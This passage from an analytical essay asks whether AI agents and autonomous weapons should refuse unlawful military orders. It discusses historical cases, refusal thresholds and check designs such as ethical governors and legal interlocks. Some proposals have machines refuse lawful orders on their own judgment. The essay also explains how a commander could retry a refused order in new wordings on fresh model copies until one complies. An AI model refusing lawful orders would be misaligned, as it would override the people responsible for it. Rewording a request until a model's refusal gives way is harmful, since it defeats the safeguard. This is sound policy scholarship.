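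Volunteers in a laboratory may not behave like people who know they are killing. Gina Perry and colleagues (2020) examined Milgram's unpublished records and found that many volunteers had doubted that the shocks were real. Those who believed they were real were more likely to stop, so Milgram's figures may overstate how many people would knowingly torture a stranger.

Reserve Police Battalion 101 is harder to explain away, because its members really killed people and could have refused. Christopher Browning reconstructed its history in *Ordinary Men* (1992), largely from postwar judicial interrogations of its members, most of whom were middle-aged men from Hamburg. On 13 July 1942 their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, told them to round up the Jews of Józefów, a village in occupied Poland, and to shoot the women, children and old people. He offered to excuse any of the older men who did not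 feel up to it. About a dozen of nearly 500 men stepped forward. Once the shooting began, others asked for different duties or slipped away. Browning estimates that between 10% and 20% of the men assigned to shoot got out of it. The rest killed about 1,500 people.

Browning also notes that no defendant in the postwar trials could document a case in which refusing to kill unarmed civilians had led to severe punishment. Some of the men may still have feared it, but Trapp had offered to excuse them and few accepted. The men who refused did not save the village. In later operations the commanders relied more on auxiliaries from Soviet territory to do the shooting, while the battalion rounded up and guarded the victims. This spared the Germans much of the distress that had made some of them stop shooting.

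Modern soldiers get some training in the law of war, and many know the rule about unlawful orders. In Air Force Times' *4 in 5 US troops surveyed understand duty to disobey illegal orders* (2025), Charli Carpenter and Geraldine Santoso describe a June 2025 survey of 818 active-duty US troops by their group at the University of Massachusetts. Only 9% said they would "obey any order", another 9% did not know and 2% had no comment. Asked to describe an unlawful order, about a quarter of the troops wrote of orders that were obviously wrong, criminal or unconstitutional. Unprompted, 26% mentioned harming civilians.

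Far fewer, between a third and a half, said they would refuse a particular order to torture prisoners, attack a city with a nuclear weapon, or kill civilians by gunfire or starvation. Of the troops who were asked the nuclear question first, 69% said they would obey, compared with 56% of those who had first answered questions about the duty to disobey. In a separate comparison, troops reminded that shooting civilians violates international law were 8 percentage points more willing to disobey.

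These answers probably overstate how many troops would refuse. Carpenter herself calls what they would do in practice "a murkier question" in a column quoted in UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*. Milgram asked 110 people, including 39 psychiatrists, how far they would go in his experiment, and all of them predicted they would stop before the end. But the survey also shows that a few minutes' thought about the law can change a soldier's answer, which is an argument for training people as well as machines.

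The troops also described less open ways to resist, such as asking questions, creating diversions, going absent without leave or "becoming violently ill". The criminologist Eva Whitehead, whose research Carpenter and Santoso cite, studied real cases of disobedience and found that even indirect refusals make it easier for others to refuse, though open refusals work best. No army would want a machine that pretended to break down, so the only method a designer could reasonably copy is an open refusal with a stated reason.

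### The boat strikes and the lawmakers' video

A dispute in the United States since late 2025 shows how hard it can be to resist an order from the top that a lawyer has approved. US forces began attacking boats in the Caribbean that the administration said were carrying drugs. Admiral Alvin Holsey, who led US Southern Command, had reportedly raised concerns about the strikes, and he decided in October to step down. His command's senior military lawyer apparently disapproved of them too, but more senior officials overruled him. The former Army lawyer writing in Deccan Herald considers these events significant. The strikes continued, so the events also show how little an objection may achieve, even from someone near the top.

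According to the column, the Harvard law professor Jack Goldsmith thinks the Justice Department's classified memorandum defending the strikes works as a "golden shield" against prosecution for subordinates who act within its guidance. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan also quote Goldsmith when they argue that the threat of prosecuting subordinates is a powerful check on officials. If he is right on both points, a government can remove much of that check with a legal opinion, even before machines replace any soldiers. Still, the memorandum cannot legalise killing prisoners, and the columnist thinks a crew who saw children on a boat might be obliged not to fire.

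On 18 November 2025, six Democratic members of Congress who had served in the military or intelligence services published a video reminding troops that they must refuse illegal orders. President Trump called this "SEDITIOUS BEHAVIOR, punishable by DEATH!" Soon afterwards, the Washington Post reported an order to kill the survivors of a strike in the Caribbean (The Nation, 2026). The White House acknowledged a second strike and defended it as lawful.

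If the survivors were shipwrecked and no longer fighting, killing them was one of the clearest examples of an act that a soldier must refuse. Yet the strike went ahead. In February 2026 a grand jury in Washington declined to indict the six lawmakers, and a federal judge temporarily blocked the Pentagon from punishing one of them, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain. Neither decision settled whether the strikes were lawful.

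Cases like these show only part of what human refusal achieves, because they all involve orders that were given. A leader who expects his officers to refuse an order may never give it, and historians seldom find records of orders that leaders decided not to give. Human refusal may therefore prevent more crimes than the known cases suggest, though nobody can say how many more.

### A hundred soldiers and a hundred copies

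Even a low rate of refusal can matter if many people have to take part. If 100 soldiers receive a criminal order and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4%.

If 100 copies of one AI model replaced the soldiers, and all received the same information and decided alike, either all of them would refuse or none would. The average number of refusals would still be five, but the chance of at least one refusal would be only 5%, whereas at least one soldier would refuse on almost every occasion.

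Real soldiers do not decide independently, because they train together, watch each other and fear each other's contempt. If 100 soldiers each had an independent 5% chance of refusing, the chance of at least one refusal would be over 99%. If they instead formed ten squads that each decided as one, with the same 5% chance per squad, it would fall to 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Copies of a model may not decide exactly alike, since they may have different sensor data. Armies could also use several different models, although models trained on similar data may make similar mistakes.

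How much this matters depends on the number of refusals it takes to stop the crime.

| Refusals needed to stop the crime | Chance with 100 independent soldiers | Chance with 100 identical copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.4% | 5% |
| 5 | 56% | 5% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 5% |

If the crime fails only when ten or more refuse, identical machines offer better protection than human soldiers. If five soldiers out of 100 refuse, they may be easy to replace, but if every machine refuses, the commander has none left to carry out the order.

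A single refusal can stop a crime if the person who refuses is indispensable, for example because he flies the only aircraft in range or because two officers must release a weapon together. If each soldier controls a different group of victims, one refusal can save that group. At Kafr Qasim, officers in neighbouring villages saved people by letting them go home, though they could not help the villagers whom other policemen were shooting. One person can also save lives by intervening or raising the alarm. During the My Lai massacre, Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot, landed between the soldiers and a group of fleeing villagers, arranged to fly the villagers out and reported the killing to his superiors.

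A refusal achieves much less when someone else can do the job. In 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead China's 38th Group Army against the protesters in Beijing. The army removed him and a court later sent him to prison, but his troops went into the city under other officers. The dozen men who stepped forward at Józefów made no difference to the number of dead. A machine that refuses is even easier to replace than a general if the commander has another model that will obey.

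A commander can also easily retry a refused order on a new copy of the model. If a model refuses a criminal order 90% of the time, and each new wording has an independent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of ten wordings succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. A soldier would remember the first nine attempts and become suspicious, but a new copy might have no record of them unless its designers had made the copies share their refused orders.

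### Crimes that nobody ordered

The argument from many hands concerns crimes that superiors order, but soldiers also commit crimes against their orders. In November 2005, after a roadside bomb killed a US Marine in Haditha, Iraq, other Marines killed 24 Iraqi civilians. An autonomous weapon would have no desire to avenge a friend's death.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, develops this reply in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He argues that robots could eventually behave more lawfully than soldiers, partly because they need not protect themselves and have no fear or anger to cloud their judgment. He relies on a 2006 survey of more than 1,700 soldiers and Marines in Iraq by a US Army mental health team. About one in ten admitted to mistreating non-combatants, for example by hitting them or needlessly damaging their property. Those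 with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so. Only 55% of the soldiers and 40% of the Marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant.

These figures weaken the case for relying on human conscience, since many soldiers would not report a crime even when nobody had ordered them to tolerate it, but they do not weaken the case against machines that always obey. Such machines would prevent some revenge killings in an army with law-abiding commanders, but they would remove one of the few obstacles to massacres in an army whose commanders order them. O'Keefe et al. do not claim that AI agents will increase lawbreaking overall, and the net effect would differ between armies.

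A machine that refused criminal orders could offer both protections. O'Keefe et al. point out that some people will always be bad, whereas makers can design how AI agents behave. Whatever goes on inside such an agent, its makers can train it to act as if the law imposed obligations and not merely penalties. It would also have no career to protect or comrades to disappoint, concerns that keep many soldiers from refusing. Even a modest success rate would compare well with Józefów. But to match the 99.4% chance that at least one of 100 independent soldiers refuses, a model making a single decision would have to get it right 99.4% of the time.

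The same control over design is also the main weakness of this reply. Trapp's superiors could not change his men's consciences, so they had to find other men for the worst of the work. A government planning a crime may be able to order a version of the model that does not refuse. A refusing machine therefore protects people best against a commander who cannot change it, such as a company commander in an army whose government wants to obey the law.

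One way to preserve the human check is to keep AI agents out of such roles. O'Keefe et al. take no firm position on when governments should do this, but they give several reasons for doubt: AI agents could improve public services, officials may need trusted AI systems to supervise untrusted ones, and rival states may adopt AI agents anyway. With a weapon system, however, a state can keep an officer between the order and the machine and still build the machine to refuse. A criminal commander would then have to overcome both the officer, who may give in to pressure, and the machine, which may fail to recognise the crime.

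## Should a machine refuse only manifestly unlawful orders, or more?

If machines refuse the orders that a soldier would have to refuse, civilians and prisoners keep a protection they have now. Some legal scholars argue that machines should refuse much more. Their proposals and the soldier's rule give four possible thresholds for refusal.

| Threshold | What the machine or its operator could refuse | Main argument for it |
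|---|---|---|
| Obvious crimes | Manifestly unlawful orders | Most states already accept this rule for soldiers |
| Any unlawful order | Orders that break the law, whether or not this is obvious | A machine can know far more law than a soldier |
| Rules and motives | Also lawful orders that breach the rules of engagement or spring from revenge or fear | A machine can correct human error |
| Freedom to spare | Even a lawful killing | The law permits soldiers to kill the enemy but does not require it |

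### Obvious crimes

A navy that replaces a crewed aircraft with a drone could keep the safeguard the pilot provided by building the drone to refuse obviously criminal orders. It would not first have to settle any disputed point of law. This threshold is also hard to get around with a legal opinion, since shooting prisoners would look unlawful even if a lawyer had approved it.

Refusing only manifestly unlawful orders does not prevent honest mistakes. In July 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board, because its crew mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter. The order to fire would have been lawful if they had been right, so the crew had no obvious crime to refuse. Grimal and Pollard think a machine applying their broader test might have detected the airliner's identification signal and prevented the launch.

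It is also unclear to whom the crime should be obvious. Grimal and Pollard imagine a nuclear launch order that respects distinction and proportionality, although another weapon would achieve a similar result. They think that a machine with the soldier's threshold would not refuse it. Colangelo would probably call the order manifestly illegal if civilians were nearby and the recipient knew about the alternative. A machine connected to a headquarters' databases might well know about it. If "manifest" means obvious to whoever receives the order, a machine would have to refuse more orders as it learned more, until it refused most unlawful ones. To keep the threshold fixed, designers would have to ask what a person of ordinary sense would see given the machine's information but not its legal knowledge.

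### Does a machine that knows the law need the "manifest" limit?

The rule that soldiers need only refuse manifestly unlawful orders has more than one purpose, so it may still make sense for a machine that can store every treaty and military manual. Grimal and Pollard come close to the opposite view when they say that a military AI system should operate "as though it was a military lawyer".

The manifest unlawfulness standard exists partly because most soldiers are not lawyers. Grimal and Pollard doubt that the law should expect soldiers to make a full legal assessment of every instruction while doing their jobs. It would also be unfair to imprison a soldier for missing something only an expert could find. Both concerns are weaker for a machine, which can look up the law quickly and cannot go to prison.

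However, a machine can know the law without knowing the facts. A pilot ordered to bomb a farmhouse may fully understand the rules on civilians but not know who is inside, and a machine with the same view of the building would know no more than he does.

The limit also exists because armies need subordinates to presume that orders are lawful. Soldiers who cross open ground under covering fire have to know that others will follow the order to fire. Colangelo's warning about second-guessing orders rests on the same need. Even an army of trained lawyers would need the presumption, because two competent lawyers who both expect a strike on an ammunition depot to kill ten civilians may still disagree on whether that is excessive.

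Replacing soldiers with machines could make the presumption that orders are lawful more important. Copies of one model tend to make the same decisions, so a single debatable reading of the law could ground a thousand drones at once, and their commander would lose a capability that no court had prohibited.

A machine's legal knowledge is therefore a good reason for it to check more orders than a soldier would, but a weak reason for it to overrule its commander whenever they disagree. A state could build machines that refuse obvious crimes outright and question any other order they judge unlawful. Grimal and Pollard describe a mild response of this kind, "passive refusal", in which the system tells the commander what it has found and lets the commander give a similar order again. They think this is the most suitable kind of refusal even for a nuclear launch, because they expect strategic decisions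 to remain with people.

A commander who wants to commit a less obvious crime could repeat the order after the machine's warning, but a record of that warning would make it much harder for him to claim later that he did not know. The warning would also give an honest commander who had confused two buildings a chance to correct his mistake.

### Which laws count?

A machine that refuses unlawful orders needs a defined set of laws to apply. O'Keefe et al. want AI agents to refuse illegal actions, but they do not ask them to obey every law. They think refraining from murder matters much more than refraining from jaywalking, and they worry that requiring obedience to every law would be too burdensome. They give priority to the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and to basic tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence. They are most confident in their proposal where agents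 exercise government power, as they would in the armed forces.

Their list does not transfer easily to war. A drone that photographs another country's bases in peacetime probably breaks that country's law, as spying usually does, but few states would buy a drone that refused to do it. The list would have to include IHL and the state's own military criminal law.

It is harder to decide whether constitutional law belongs on the list of laws a machine should refuse to break. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, so a machine that enforced it might refuse to join a war that Congress had not authorised. American officers cannot refuse on that ground, as Lieutenant Watada found when he would not deploy to Iraq. But leaving constitutional law out altogether would also be dangerous, because a machine might then obey an order to arrest members of a parliament. A sensible list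 would probably have the machine refuse to use force against the state's own institutions, but not refuse to join a war abroad on constitutional grounds.

Even with an agreed list, the machine would need a way to handle doubtful cases. O'Keefe et al. consider letting an agent rely on its own reading of the law, but fear that it might reach radically unorthodox conclusions and act on them. They find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would rule. The agent would have to ignore some ways of escaping punishment, such as bribing a judge, hiding evidence or persuading the president to issue a pardon, because these don't affect whether the act was legal.

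Predicting how a court would rule works poorly as a test of whether a military order is lawful. O'Keefe et al. acknowledge that many rules binding the executive branch are unlikely to come before a court. Judges rarely rule on whether a particular air strike was proportionate, so a machine would have few decisions to learn from. It would have to rely more on military manuals and government legal opinions, which come from the institutions whose orders it is supposed to check.

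O'Keefe et al. also leave open how much legal risk an agent may take, though they think the answer is probably not zero. A state could tell a machine to refuse an order only if it is at least 95% sure that the order is unlawful. This threshold depends on the machine's certainty, whereas the soldier's depends on how obvious the illegality is. A machine that has read the Rome Statute might be 99% sure that expanding bullets are illegal, while the soldiers loading them don't know this. The machine would refuse an order to use them, although the order is not manifestly unlawful to anyone around it.

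### Rules of engagement, revenge and fear

Grimal and Pollard want machines to refuse some lawful orders as well. They reach this position by comparing how strictly different states tell soldiers to protect civilians and when those states let soldiers refuse orders. They reject the narrowest approach, under which a machine would refuse only manifestly unlawful orders, because it could give too much weight to the wider mission and too little to protecting civilians.

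Grimal and Pollard also reject the widest approach, which would always require the weapon and tactics that do the least harm to civilians. They imagine a soldier with two grenades, one ordinary and one that can assess whether exploding would cause disproportionate harm. He may want to save the second for a crowded town ahead, but the widest approach would make him use it now. The approach would also have machines judge orders by human dignity, as German soldiers are allowed to. They object that programmers have no usable definition of dignity, and that war is itself undignified.

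Their compromise is to check every order against IHL, other applicable treaties and the state's own rules of engagement. A government may make its rules stricter than the law to avoid turning the local population against it. The rules can also express ethical concerns in concrete terms. A machine can apply a rule against attacking inside a certain zone more easily than an instruction to "respect human dignity". In one of Grimal and Pollard's examples, a fighter pilot wants to fire at an enemy aircraft that is a lawful target, but the AI system in the pilot's own aircraft may refuse because the rules of engagement forbid attacking it there.

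Refusing orders that break the rules of engagement is easier to reconcile with military discipline than it sounds. Higher command sets these rules, so a machine that applies them against a junior officer is obeying the officer's superiors. Those superiors can also change the rules or grant an exception, which they cannot do for a war crime. Grimal and Pollard insist that the rules may add to a state's legal obligations but never reduce them. They cite the attempt under President George W. Bush to narrow the definition of torture, and say that a machine should refuse to torture a prisoner whatever its own military's doctrine allows.

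Grimal and Pollard's argument about motives is weaker. They want machines to detect orders motivated by revenge, fear or self-preservation, since such orders may have no legitimate military reason. But revenge alone does not make an attack on a lawful target unlawful. If a vengeful commander orders a strike that complies with the law and the rules of engagement, the order may look exactly like one from a calm commander.

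Fear is often a good reason to shoot. A platoon leader who calls for fire because the enemy is about to overrun his position is trying to save himself and his soldiers. Grimal and Pollard have a stronger case for aborting a launch when the instinct for self-preservation has clouded a person's judgment of proportionality. But a machine could check his estimate of civilian harm directly, without guessing at his state of mind. Motive would then matter mainly as a reason to look more closely, for instance if he has just said that he wants revenge on the village.

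### The freedom not to shoot

Some orders are lawful, comply with the rules of engagement and have a sound military purpose, yet a decent person might choose not to carry them out. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) argue that war needs people who can make that choice. Both are international lawyers in Israel, and Shany is a former member of the UN Human Rights Committee. They assume, for the sake of argument, that an autonomous weapon system could follow IHL at least as well as a human. They still object to using one unless a person can intervene in its targeting decisions.

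Shany and Shereshevsky point out that IHL specifies whom soldiers may attack but never requires or encourages them to attack every lawful target. They see the permission to kill as a compromise with the reality of war, and they think the freedom not to use it helps keep war limited. But an autonomous weapon might always use all the force the law permits against every lawful target it finds.

Their examples come from *Just and Unjust Wars*, by the American political philosopher Michael Walzer. Walzer collected accounts of soldiers who had an enemy in their sights but did not fire, often because the enemy was doing something ordinary, such as bathing, smoking or enjoying the sun. These are known as the "naked soldier" cases.

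George Orwell described deciding not to shoot an enemy soldier in the Spanish Civil War. The man jumped out of his trench and ran along the top of it half-dressed, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell admitted he was a poor shot and would probably have missed, but he also held back because of the trousers. He had come to Spain to shoot fascists, but "a man who is holding up his trousers isn't a 'Fascist'". Walzer accepts that the rules of war allow soldiers to kill such men. He thinks such refusals are nonetheless central to those rules, because the soldiers who refuse recognise the enemy as a fellow creature whose life is worth as much as their own.

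The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus, whom Shany and Shereshevsky quote, argues that a killer robot lacks a central part of human agency, "the ability to do otherwise: not to shoot the target". A soldier, unlike a robot, can put down his gun because he pities the man in front of him. Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued that a weapon that uses all the force the law allows will kill people whom a human soldier would have spared.

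Shany and Shereshevsky place more weight on the soldier's choice than on his pity. A soldier may hold his fire out of compassion, on principle or on a whim, so the outcome is not fixed in advance. They connect this to the dignity of both the soldier, who remains partly the author of his own actions, and his enemy, who can hope for a reprieve until the last moment. On their account, even a weapon that never broke the law would take away that choice and that hope.

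The law professor Kevin Jon Heller replies to arguments from compassion that anyone who counts the enemies whom soldiers spare must also count every case in which a soldier "fails to exercise compassion and intentionally kills a civilian". Suppose that in 10,000 engagements human soldiers spare 50 enemies out of pity and murder 20 civilians out of anger. Machines that always obeyed the law would kill the 50 and spare the 20, causing 30 more deaths but no murders. The comparison depends heavily on the real numbers, which would be very hard to find, since soldiers seldom report either kind of act.

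Shany and Shereshevsky emphasize choice partly to avoid this objection, because a choice can have value even if people often choose badly. But they accept that autonomous weapons could be justified if they greatly reduced suffering, though they want states to make a strong case for this first, ideally in a weapons review. Heller's comparison therefore still matters to their conclusion, because states would have to show that the machines save enough people to make up for the loss of human choice.

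The claim about choice also has difficulties. If a whim is enough to keep the outcome open, a weapon could do the same by randomly sparing one lawful target in twenty, and few people would think this restored anyone's dignity. The value must lie in a person making the decision, and Shany and Shereshevsky seem to agree. They concede that a machine that imitated human restraint would weaken their argument from the structure of IHL, but they are less sure that it would answer their argument about agency, since its restraint would also be programmed.

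Many weapons already leave little room for last-minute mercy. Orwell could see the man's trousers, whereas an artillery crew firing at a map reference twenty kilometres away cannot see anyone. Shany and Shereshevsky acknowledge a version of this problem when a soldier relies on coordinates from a distant command centre. They answer that he can still formally refuse, even if pressure or trust in software makes refusal unlikely. The men at Józefów could refuse too, and most of them went on shooting. Keeping a person at the trigger preserves the possibility of mercy, but it may not spare many people.

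The legal basis for requiring a person is also uncertain. Shany and Shereshevsky find some support in IHL's principle of humanity and more in human rights law. In 2019 the Human Rights Committee said that autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raise difficult questions about the right to life, and that states should not develop and use such weapons without establishing that they comply with that right. Shany and Shereshevsky admit that the committee did not answer these questions, and they would prefer states to write a specific rule.

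### A strike on retreating soldiers

Suppose a commander orders an armed drone to attack forty enemy soldiers who are walking away from the front. They still carry their weapons, none has surrendered, and no civilians are nearby. They pose no immediate threat, but they remain lawful targets. In February 1991, American and allied aircraft bombed Iraqi columns retreating from Kuwait, and the Pentagon later defended the bombing by arguing that retreat does not protect soldiers from attack.

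The ICRC tried to narrow this permission in its 2009 guidance on civilians who take part in fighting. Citing the principles of humanity and military necessity, it argued that attackers should use the least harmful means available, even against lawful targets, which could sometimes mean capturing people instead of killing them. Shany and Shereshevsky report that key states and commentators largely rejected the guidance.

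A drone that refuses only obvious crimes would therefore attack. So would a drone that refuses any unlawful order, unless it detected something that made the attack unlawful, such as a white flag or wounded men who could no longer fight. If the commander ordered the drones to kill everyone, including anyone who tried to surrender, both should refuse, because that is plainly a crime.

Under Grimal and Pollard's test, the answer depends on the rules of engagement. If these allow attacks only on forces that still threaten a nearby town, the drone should refuse a strike that the law permits. If the rules allow the strike but the commander says he wants revenge for a friend who died the day before, the military reason for it is still good, since soldiers who escape today may fight tomorrow. Another commander might give the same order for that reason alone, so it would be odd for the drone to spare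 the forty men only because this commander stated his motive.

Shany and Shereshevsky would want a person to be able to stop the attack. An operator watching the video might see one man carrying another on his back and decide not to fire. IHL allows this, but his own army may punish him for disobeying a lawful order. Orwell, as far as anyone knows, had no order to shoot the man he spared. People with discretion over an attack therefore have much more of the freedom IHL allows than an operator under a direct order does.

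Commanders and governments have more of that freedom, and they can use it without firing the weapons themselves. President George H. W. Bush stopped the ground war in 1991 within two days of the bombing of the retreating columns, partly out of concern that further killing would look like a massacre. He could have stopped a fleet of autonomous drones the same way, provided they obeyed orders to stop.

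## How would a machine recognise an unlawful order?

Whatever threshold a state chooses, its engineers need a way to tell which orders cross it. An order reaches a machine as words, code or coordinates, but its legality usually depends on who is at the target location and what they are doing. Most proposed designs put a separate check between the order and the weapon. They differ mainly in what the check compares the order with.

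### Four stages

Grimal and Pollard call their design "robot rules of engagement". They borrow the idea of a "system of systems" from military strategists. Each component does one job, as steering, braking and lane recognition do in a self-driving car. Their components check an order in four stages:

1. The machine authenticates the order by confirming that it comes from someone entitled to give it.
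2. It checks whether the target is a military objective, whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive, and whether the attackers have taken all practicable precautions.
3. It compares the order with other treaties, human rights law, military manuals and the rules of engagement, and looks for motives such as revenge.
4. It carries out the order or refuses it.

Refusal can take three forms. In a passive refusal, the mildest, the machine warns the commander but still lets him repeat his order. In an active refusal, it rejects the order immediately but still accepts similar ones. In a preventative refusal, it rejects the order and blocks similar ones. Grimal and Pollard expect a machine that cannot authenticate an order to usually reject it and ask for clarification. Active and passive refusal are similar because both let the commander try again, but designers could separate them by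 requiring new evidence after an active refusal.

The second and third stages repeat for as long as the machine is carrying out the order, because a lawful attack can become unlawful within a minute. *A method for ethical AI in Defence* (2022) gives the example of a vehicle driving through a town, where the likely damage to nearby people and buildings changes constantly. It also describes Athena AI, an Australian tool that helps operators by identifying people and objects they may not target. Repeated checks also fit the law, which requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection.

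Grimal and Pollard offer an outline without software, and an error in it shows how easily mistakes can arise in turning a legal rule into code. They word the proportionality question backwards in their diagram, so a machine built literally from it would refuse proportionate strikes and carry out excessive ones. Their text makes the intended meaning clear, and a human reader would probably correct the mistake without noticing it.

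The second stage is the hardest to build. Grimal and Pollard argue that programmers can code distinction and proportionality by assigning values to people and objects, though they admit this is controversial. According to *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), no known program of this kind could work out whether an attack is proportionate.

How hard it is to distinguish lawful targets from civilians and civilian objects depends on where the weapon operates. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics who think autonomous weapons violate the principle of distinction misunderstand it and define the weapons too broadly. Sari (2026), a professor of international law at Exeter, observes that armed forces have so far used automated weapons mainly against targets such as missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians. In a town, a machine would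 also have to judge people and buildings whose legal status depends on what people are doing at the time.

### From a landmine to a humanoid soldier

Grimal and Pollard try their test on four scenarios. The weapon in the first, an anti-personnel mine, cannot apply the test. It explodes when the weight on its pressure plate passes a set limit. People made all the legal judgments when they chose the mine and where to lay it, and the mine cannot refuse afterwards.

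In the second scenario, a fighter pilot's own aircraft can refuse to fire. Logging in at the start of the shift authenticates the pilot, and the onboard system then checks the decision to fire. It may have information that falling debris would endanger troops on the ground whom the pilot cannot see in bad weather. Grimal and Pollard suggest that the third stage might be unnecessary in a fast dogfight. But that stage contains the rules of engagement, so a machine that skipped it could attack in a zone where those rules forbid attacks.

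It makes sense to keep the check on precautions even in a dogfight. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that a party that deliberately shortens the time for verifying targets cannot use the lack of time as an excuse for not taking precautions.

In the third scenario, an AI system in a command centre orders a humanoid robot to secure a city block full of enemy fighters and to obtain information about a suspected attack "by any means necessary". The robot treats this as two orders. It can check the first like any other attack. For the second, it should ask what the phrase means. If nobody answers, it can avoid torture either by reading the phrase as "by any lawful means" and continuing, or by reading it as permission to torture and refusing. The robot can handle the ambiguity because the ban on torture has no exceptions, whatever the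 facts about the prisoner or the suspected attack.

### A nuclear launch order

In the last scenario, two nuclear powers are at war. The president of one orders a nuclear strike, and the order passes through strategic command to a submarine commander and to a general in charge of at least two other launch sites. Then all communications fail. Grimal and Pollard compare this to the 1995 film *Crimson Tide*, in which two submarine officers disagree about whether to launch after receiving an unreadable message that may have cancelled the order.

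A system for authenticating an American president's launch orders already exists. The president carries a card with a personal code, known as the "biscuit", and a military aide carries the "football", the case that contains the authorisation system. Grimal and Pollard suggest that the football could also run the legal checks, so that a mistaken order never leaves the president's side. They think machine checks are most useful high in the chain of command, because once an order has gone to several recipients, one launch site may refuse it while another fires.

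A machine on the submarine would refuse if it found no legitimate military target, or if it found evidence that the target was the civilian population. Grimal and Pollard suggest that it might have to accept the launch as proportionate if strategic command had authorised all the expected collateral damage. The proportionality check would then lose most of its value, because the machine would rely on the judgment of the people whose order it was checking.

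The duty to take precautions gives the machine more to check. If it calculated that another weapon would achieve a similar result, it should hold the launch at least until it had more information. If it had determined before communications failed that the state had tried every other appropriate means, it should allow the launch. Grimal and Pollard do not want it to block every nuclear launch, because the International Court of Justice's 1996 advisory opinion did not rule out all use of nuclear weapons.

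The passive refusal they prefer here would work like a "gut feeling". With communications down, the warning would reach only the submarine's commander, who could still launch. It would help only if he took it seriously.

An American rule requires two people to verify a launch order at every stage. Grimal and Pollard make the riskier suggestion that a machine could conceivably replace one of them. They also say that a malfunction matters less in a checking machine than in a weapon, because the checker cannot authorise force. But a machine that replaced one of the two people could mistakenly approve an order that the person might have refused. Adding the machine as a third check would avoid this problem.

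### The ethical governor

Researchers had built a simpler version of such a check more than a decade earlier. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes a prototype governor that sits between a robot's planning software and its weapons. The governor tests any lethal action the software proposes before the robot can carry it out.

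The governor's programmers derive its constraints from the law of war and the rules of engagement, and write each one in a formal logic, such as deontic logic, which represents what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), the governor vetoes any action that would violate a prohibition or leave an obligation unfulfilled. If it allows the action, it looks for the combination of weapon, targeting pattern and release position that is most likely to neutralise the target with the least collateral damage. After a veto, it notifies the planning software, which can look for another plan, and warns the operator of a possible breach.

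In 2006, American forces in Afghanistan had more than a hundred suspected Taliban fighters in view at a funeral but did not attack because their rules barred strikes on cemeteries. A program can apply a rule like that with a map and the target's coordinates.

People could override the veto. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that a "responsibility advisor" would explain the refusal to the operator and require two people to approve the use of the weapon. The system would also send a message to military lawyers for later review, which he hoped would discourage illegal attacks. He did not know whether the Pentagon intended to use his design.

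Critics have focused on the information the governor receives. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) asks how anyone can ensure that the robot classifies a situation correctly. If its cameras and software label a shepherd as a gunman, the governor will treat him as one, even if its rules are correct.

*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) uses variations on the trolley problem, the dilemma about diverting a runaway tram to save some people at the cost of others, to construct cases in which a machine provably cannot meet its designers' standards. The first cases involve goals that openly contradict each other, and later ones involve less obvious conflicts. A governor that enforces only prohibitions on attack avoids many of these deadlocks, since it can obey every prohibition by holding fire. One that also enforces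 duties to act, such as a duty to defend a field hospital, may face situations in which every available action breaks a rule.

In 2017 Shim and Arkin reused the architecture in healthcare, where the governor monitored interactions between a patient with Parkinson's disease and a caregiver. Other researchers used model checking, a method of proving mathematically how a program will behave, to prove that an autonomous aircraft would choose the plan that raised the least ethical concern. But such a proof assumes that the machine's information is correct, and Human Rights Watch notes that formal methods and simulations can assess AI systems only partially.

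### Weapons that refuse only protected targets

In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, Galliott and Scholz (2018) propose a machine that does much less reasoning. They class Arkin's governor as the most advanced step towards a "maximally just" system, which would reason about everything that is ethically permissible, including proportionality. They think such a system's complexity gives it more chances to make fatal errors. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) adds that it may not satisfy the human judgments that IHL requires.

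Their alternative is a "minimally just" weapon. People choose the target, and the weapon has a short, fixed list of things it must not hit, such as a red cross, a protected site or someone who is surrendering. It can abort an attack but never start one. If it fails to recognise a hospital, it strikes, as an ordinary bomb would. The added danger is that it may abort a lawful strike on which soldiers' lives depend.

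The case for such a weapon is strongest when the attackers have made an honest mistake. On 3 October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The crew had confused it with a nearby building that they believed the Taliban held. The US military's investigation found that the crew had sent headquarters the coordinates they were about to fire on, and that headquarters had a no-strike list that included the hospital, but nobody noticed the match. A machine could have stopped the attack by checking the coordinates against the list, without any legal reasoning.

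The weapon is designed to react only to the *unexpected* presence of a protected object. If the targeting staff already know about the red cross and order the strike anyway, the weapon attacks. Galliott and Scholz include this exception because an enemy may paint red crosses on buildings that are lawful targets.

### Checks against the mission plan

A more recent proposal is to check a machine's actions against the plan its commander approved. Blycha and colleagues, who also propose a registry tying each AI system to a responsible person, describe a "legal interlock", a component that tests every action before the machine takes it. In the military version, a planner writes an ordinary operation order and pairs its paragraphs with machine-readable rules. Each rule specifies a condition, what it permits or forbids, and any notice the machine must give. An officer approves the plan, and the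 system records that officer as the person who set its limits.

The interlock allows the action, denies it, escalates it to a designated person, or forwards it to a central system that holds information the interlock lacks. After an escalation, the machine may do only what that person approved.

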